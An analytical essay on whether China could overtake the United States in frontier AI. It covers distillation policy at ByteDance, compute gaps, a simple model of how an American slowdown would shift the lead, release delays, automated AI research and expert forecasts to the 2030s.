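In most published forecasts, American companies stay ahead until about 2030, mainly because they have far more compute. If the United States slowed its laboratories, Chinese progress would probably slow too, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Whether China would still take the lead depends on how fast it could progress alone, which nobody has measured.

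### Does following stop a country from leading?

Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which created TikTok, thinks China might take the lead. In July 2026 he told ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, not to improve its models by distilling competitors' models. Distillation can keep narrowing the gap with the frontier but will hardly let anyone get past it, he said, according to a paraphrase from the Chinese outlet LatePost that Hindustan Times repeated. He also told the team to "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals", according to Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*.

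Accounts of his motive differ. The Information, an American technology publication, reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. But Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* relays a Chinese report that the restrictions began in 2023, well before Washington threatened sanctions over distillation. AI Under Heaven adds that ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's products before then. It is also unclear how strict the rule is. AI Under Heaven describes a ban on distilling any model from outside ByteDance, while TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) reports only that Seed would not rely on distillation.

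The policy has held ByteDance back. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that several smaller Chinese companies now have better models than ByteDance. ByteDance can withstand this because it earns its money elsewhere, but a start-up that depends on its models for income probably couldn't. If the ban really dates from 2023, ByteDance has had three years to benefit from its independence and still doesn't lead even in China. Perhaps original research takes longer than that to produce results, or perhaps ByteDance would be behind even without the ban.

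Imitation may hold a company back for several reasons. A distilled model mostly learns what its teacher can already do. A company that buys answers also has less reason to build its own training tasks and data systems, which it would need if it reached the front. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese laboratories distilled Claude instead of building such systems "just to be fast". A company with few chips also takes less risk if it lets others find out which ideas work. Liang Wenfeng was warning about this habit in 2024 when he said that China could remain a follower forever.

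The Chinese government has not discouraged distillation. On 1 August 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, defended it as a legitimate technical practice, even though the party's current five-year plan calls for technological self-reliance. AI Under Heaven suggests that officials may accept dependence for now as a way to become self-reliant later.

Some experts compare China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but can never overtake it. The director of a cyberspace institute at Fudan University in Shanghai rejected this comparison in Global Times' *Calling China-US AI competition ‘water-skiing’ is mere self-deception*. He pointed out that people who surf behind a boat let go of the rope, and objected to the assumption that new technology can start only in the West. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the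 objection is reasonable. A water-skier depends entirely on the boat, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have invented important methods of their own. ChinaTalk's comparison to cycling suggests nearly the opposite conclusion, because a rider who has saved energy behind the leader often wins the sprint.

American AI companies have followed rivals and later overtaken them. OpenAI built its language models on the Transformer, which Google invented. Anthropic released its first reasoning model more than five months after OpenAI's, and a little over a year later its Mythos Preview set the standard in hacking that others tried to match. Both companies copied what was useful and had enough compute left to try new ideas. A company that follows can therefore still take the lead later, unless it uses all its resources to keep up.

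### Why electric cars may be a poor guide to AI

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has pointed to electric vehicles and advanced manufacturing as fields where Chinese companies quickly became world leaders, according to eWeek. BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025, and in 2022 the International Energy Agency put China's share of every main stage of solar-panel manufacturing above 80%.

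The switch to batteries made much of the experience of carmakers such as Volkswagen and Toyota less valuable, so their Chinese competitors did not have to build a better petrol engine. An equivalent change in AI would be a new approach that needed much less compute, or one that suited Chinese chips better than Nvidia's. Yao thinks Chinese researchers are expert at getting the most out of existing methods but are still unwilling to take the risks that would "define the next paradigm".

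Part of the AI market works like the market for solar panels, which became cheaper over many years without changing much in what they did, so the lowest-cost producer could win. Global Times cites J.P. Morgan data for September showing that Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, though it concedes that this reflects preferences in one market. China may already lead in cheap AI that companies can run themselves, but a customer with a very hard problem will still pay for a better model.

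The car and solar companies also had two advantages that Chinese AI companies lack. They could buy foreign manufacturing equipment while they learned to make their own, whereas export controls keep the best AI chips from Chinese developers. And their sales paid for bigger factories. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because they give most of their best models away. This makes it harder for them to buy more compute as their models become popular, even when someone will sell it to them.

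### If American laboratories slowed down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow progress for the sake of safety. But he warned, in a passage quoted by Qian, that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. If American progress stopped for a year and China kept advancing at its usual speed, a seven-month American lead would become a five-month Chinese one.

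Many people in Washington agree that America can't risk slowing down. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Some of those who make this argument also benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have used the Chinese threat to resist regulation, beginning with Mark Zuckerberg's warning to the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Amodei's call met suspicion in China, where Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept going.

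ChinaTalk gives the most detailed reply to the fear that China would overtake the United States. It argues that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese progress would slow too, because Chinese laboratories would have less to distil and fewer proven methods to copy.

A small model shows where the two sides disagree. Measure the gap *G* in months of progress at America's usual pace, and set that pace at 1. Let *u* be the pace after a slowdown, and let *s* be the pace at which Chinese laboratories could improve with no help from following. Following adds *f* × *G* to their pace, since a bigger gap leaves more to copy. Each month the gap then changes by

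*u* − *s* − *f* × *G*.

Suppose the present gap of seven months is stable. Then *f* must equal (1 − *s*) / 7, and after an American slowdown the gap settles at

*G* = 7 × (*u* − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

If *s* is greater than *u*, the answer is negative, which means that China overtakes.

| China's own pace (*s*) | America slows to three-quarters of its usual pace | America slows to half its usual pace |
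|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | China settles 4.7 months behind | China settles 2.3 months behind |
| 0.5 | China settles 3.5 months behind | The gap shrinks towards zero |
| 0.7 | China settles 1.2 months behind | China overtakes after about 21 months |
| 1 (following adds nothing) | China overtakes after 28 months | China overtakes after 14 months |

The last row shows the common view. ChinaTalk's reply implies that *s* is well below 1. Both sides could be partly right, because America loses some of its lead in every row but loses all of it only if it slows to less than China's own pace. The model is crude, and the benefit of following may not grow in proportion to the gap. The model also doesn't cover what happens after China overtakes America. American companies could then follow China, and could do so easily as long as Chinese companies kept publishing their methods and weights.

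The estimate that China would be about 13 months behind without distillation measures China's distance from the leader, not its speed, so it can't be used to work out *s*. A country could stay 13 months behind while improving exactly as fast as the leader.

In the model, stopping distillation always helps America because it slows China. Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may come to regret stopping it, because China would slow down when America did if it kept following, but might take the lead if it became independent. That worry makes sense only if being cut off eventually makes Chinese laboratories better at original research, which is what Zhang hopes for at ByteDance.

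### Limits on American compute or methods

A government could slow AI by limiting how much compute each laboratory uses. ChinaTalk concludes that America would lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. IFP's conversion of 3.25 months for each doubling of compute gives a rough idea of the loss. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and the lead that compute alone provides would fall from 13 months to just under ten.

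A longer freeze would do more damage. If American compute stayed the same while China's doubled every year, the American lead from compute would shrink by 3.25 months a year, and China would match American compute after four years. But China could double its compute for that long only if it kept getting American chips or greatly increased its own production.

Limits on methods are harder to assess. The most discussed rule would restrict using AI to automate AI research. It might slow American companies only a little at present, but it would slow them more as automation improved. If Chinese companies ignored the same limit and their automated AI researchers worked well, *s* could exceed *u* even with less compute.

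China might also slow down for its own reasons. In 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI, Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk. The rules still burden companies but no longer keep them from releasing models, and most of the compliance work goes into political censorship. A Chinese model that could hack as well as Mythos Preview might lead Beijing to intervene again. But Chinese officials have shown no interest in slowing down at America's request. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

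### Longer delays and greater secrecy

American companies could also keep developing at full speed but release their models later. Suppose a company releases a model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese developer matches it seven months after the release. The true gap, counted from when the model was finished, is nine months. If the company waited another six months, it would release the model eight months after finishing it.

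If the Chinese developer needs to learn from the released model, it will still match that model seven months after release, and the true gap will grow to 15 months. If the developer gains nothing from the release, it will match the model on the original date. The true gap will still be nine months, but the public will see a gap of one month because the model will have been on sale for only that long.

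The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. ChinaTalk expects longer delays to preserve the true American lead and perhaps extend it. They would also make China look closer than it is. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* argues that a Chinese laboratory could take first place on a major public leaderboard. If American companies were keeping better models to themselves, that ranking would be weak evidence of which country was ahead.

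Complete secrecy would deprive Chinese developers of more than delays would, but an American company that sold nothing would lose the income that pays for its chips. ChinaTalk expects delays to cost American laboratories some revenue, though it doubts all of the lost business would go to Chinese laboratories.

American companies became somewhat more secretive in 2026. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. The US government also intervened. ChinaTalk describes what was in effect mandatory advance approval for the most powerful models, and the host of another ChinaTalk discussion says that President Trump took Claude Fable offline. But Anthropic and OpenAI still sell very strong models to the public, so Chinese developers have lost access to the newest ones for months rather than permanently. Anthropic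 says that some Chinese companies also seem to be moving away from open weights and keeping their best models private.

Tang Jie of Z.ai said in January 2026 that the gap with America might be widening, because American companies had many models they had not shown to the public. Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview in-house for six weeks, but outsiders can't infer from that how many stronger models remain hidden.

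### When AI does the research

A widening gap would matter most if AI systems took over much of AI research. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute would then compound. A company with more compute can run more experiments and more copies of its best model to plan them. The experiments lead to better methods and then a better model, which speeds up the next round of research. This mechanism is plausible, though the argument also supports the tighter chip controls that Anthropic wants. Some Chinese researchers also expect AI systems to take over much of AI research. Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team predicted that "AI training AI" would become a reality, according to Caixin Global's *AI industry at a turning point as chatbots hit their limits* (2026).

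Faster research can increase America's advantage even if China stays the same number of months behind. If American progress doubled in speed next year, a seven-month lag would equal about 14 months of progress at today's pace. In hacking, for example, the leader might have seven months to use abilities that nobody else could defend against, and those abilities would be further ahead of its competitors'.

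China's lag could also grow. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told Hindustan Times that a model able to build its own successor may rely on sophisticated infrastructure that a company doesn't get by distilling. China's large supply of scientists would help less than it does now. AI Futures Project thinks that having two to four times as much research talent as America would barely help China, because a shortage of chips for experiments would hold the extra researchers back. It adds that OpenAI already spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests OpenAI finds compute harder to do without.

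The gap might also stay small. An improvement found by an AI system is still a method that another laboratory can copy, and China's own AI researchers could help copy it quickly. AI Futures Project says such methods leak easily. Competitors can learn a good deal by talking to a model or reading its documentation, and they can hire the people who built it. A company could prevent more leaks by moving its researchers to a guarded base and taking away their phones, but many would resign and the work would slow.

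China could close the gap more suddenly by stealing an automated researcher, but the American company would still have more chips and would pull ahead again unless progress had reached some limit. If research became so difficult that even automated laboratories slowed down, methods would have more time to spread to China before the leader found new ones.

### What forecasters expect

ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* recounts some of the clearest forecasts by Chinese experts, made at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Z.ai hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The best-known estimate was a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. eWeek attributes it to the speakers collectively, but other reports credit Lin. One speaker thought even 20% might be highly optimistic. Lin's reason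 was that American laboratories had, by his account, ten to a hundred times as much compute.

Yao was more hopeful. He said that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, but that China would have to make better chips, get more businesses to use AI, and spend more of its effort on basic research. His forecast is compatible with Lin's, since an outcome with a 20% chance could easily happen. Despite his remarks about a widening gap, Tang also had hopes for researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s, if companies gave them more time for work that didn't lead straight to a product.

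These forecasts carry some weight because Chinese companies gain little from telling the public that they will probably lose, though they might want more government support or easier access to chips. The forecasts also came before most of the events of 2026, and opinion changed more than once that year. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that people in American AI had believed they were pulling away from China and were now a little afraid.

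Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Tang predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos by the end of 2026, but none had by early December. IAPS, an American think tank, predicted a match in February 2027, about ten months after Mythos Preview's release, and its forecast looks more likely to be right.

Anthropic describes two possible futures for 2028. In the first, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models already have. In the second, lax controls allow Chinese companies to come within a few months of the American ones. Anthropic warns in its introduction that they might even overtake, but its detailed description of the second future still has China slightly behind. AI Futures Project also expects America to win if the decisive advances come in 2027 or 2028, because America has more chips and the group doubts that China could manufacture enough of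 its own by then.

The 2030s are much less certain. AI Futures Project thinks a slight American lead in 2027 could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if chip controls are weakly enforced, while a strong lead could last until 2035 or longer if they are strictly enforced. The difference comes mainly from whether China can make enough of its own chips early or late in the 2030s.

Critics of the controls think the policy has brought that date closer. A speaker based in China, quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, says that cutting off foreign suppliers forced Chinese chip companies to work together, and that the Biden administration made this mistake because it expected human-level AI too soon. AI Futures Project wants the controls tightened, but it agrees that timing matters and expects China to be in a strong position if the decisive advances don't come until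 the 2030s.
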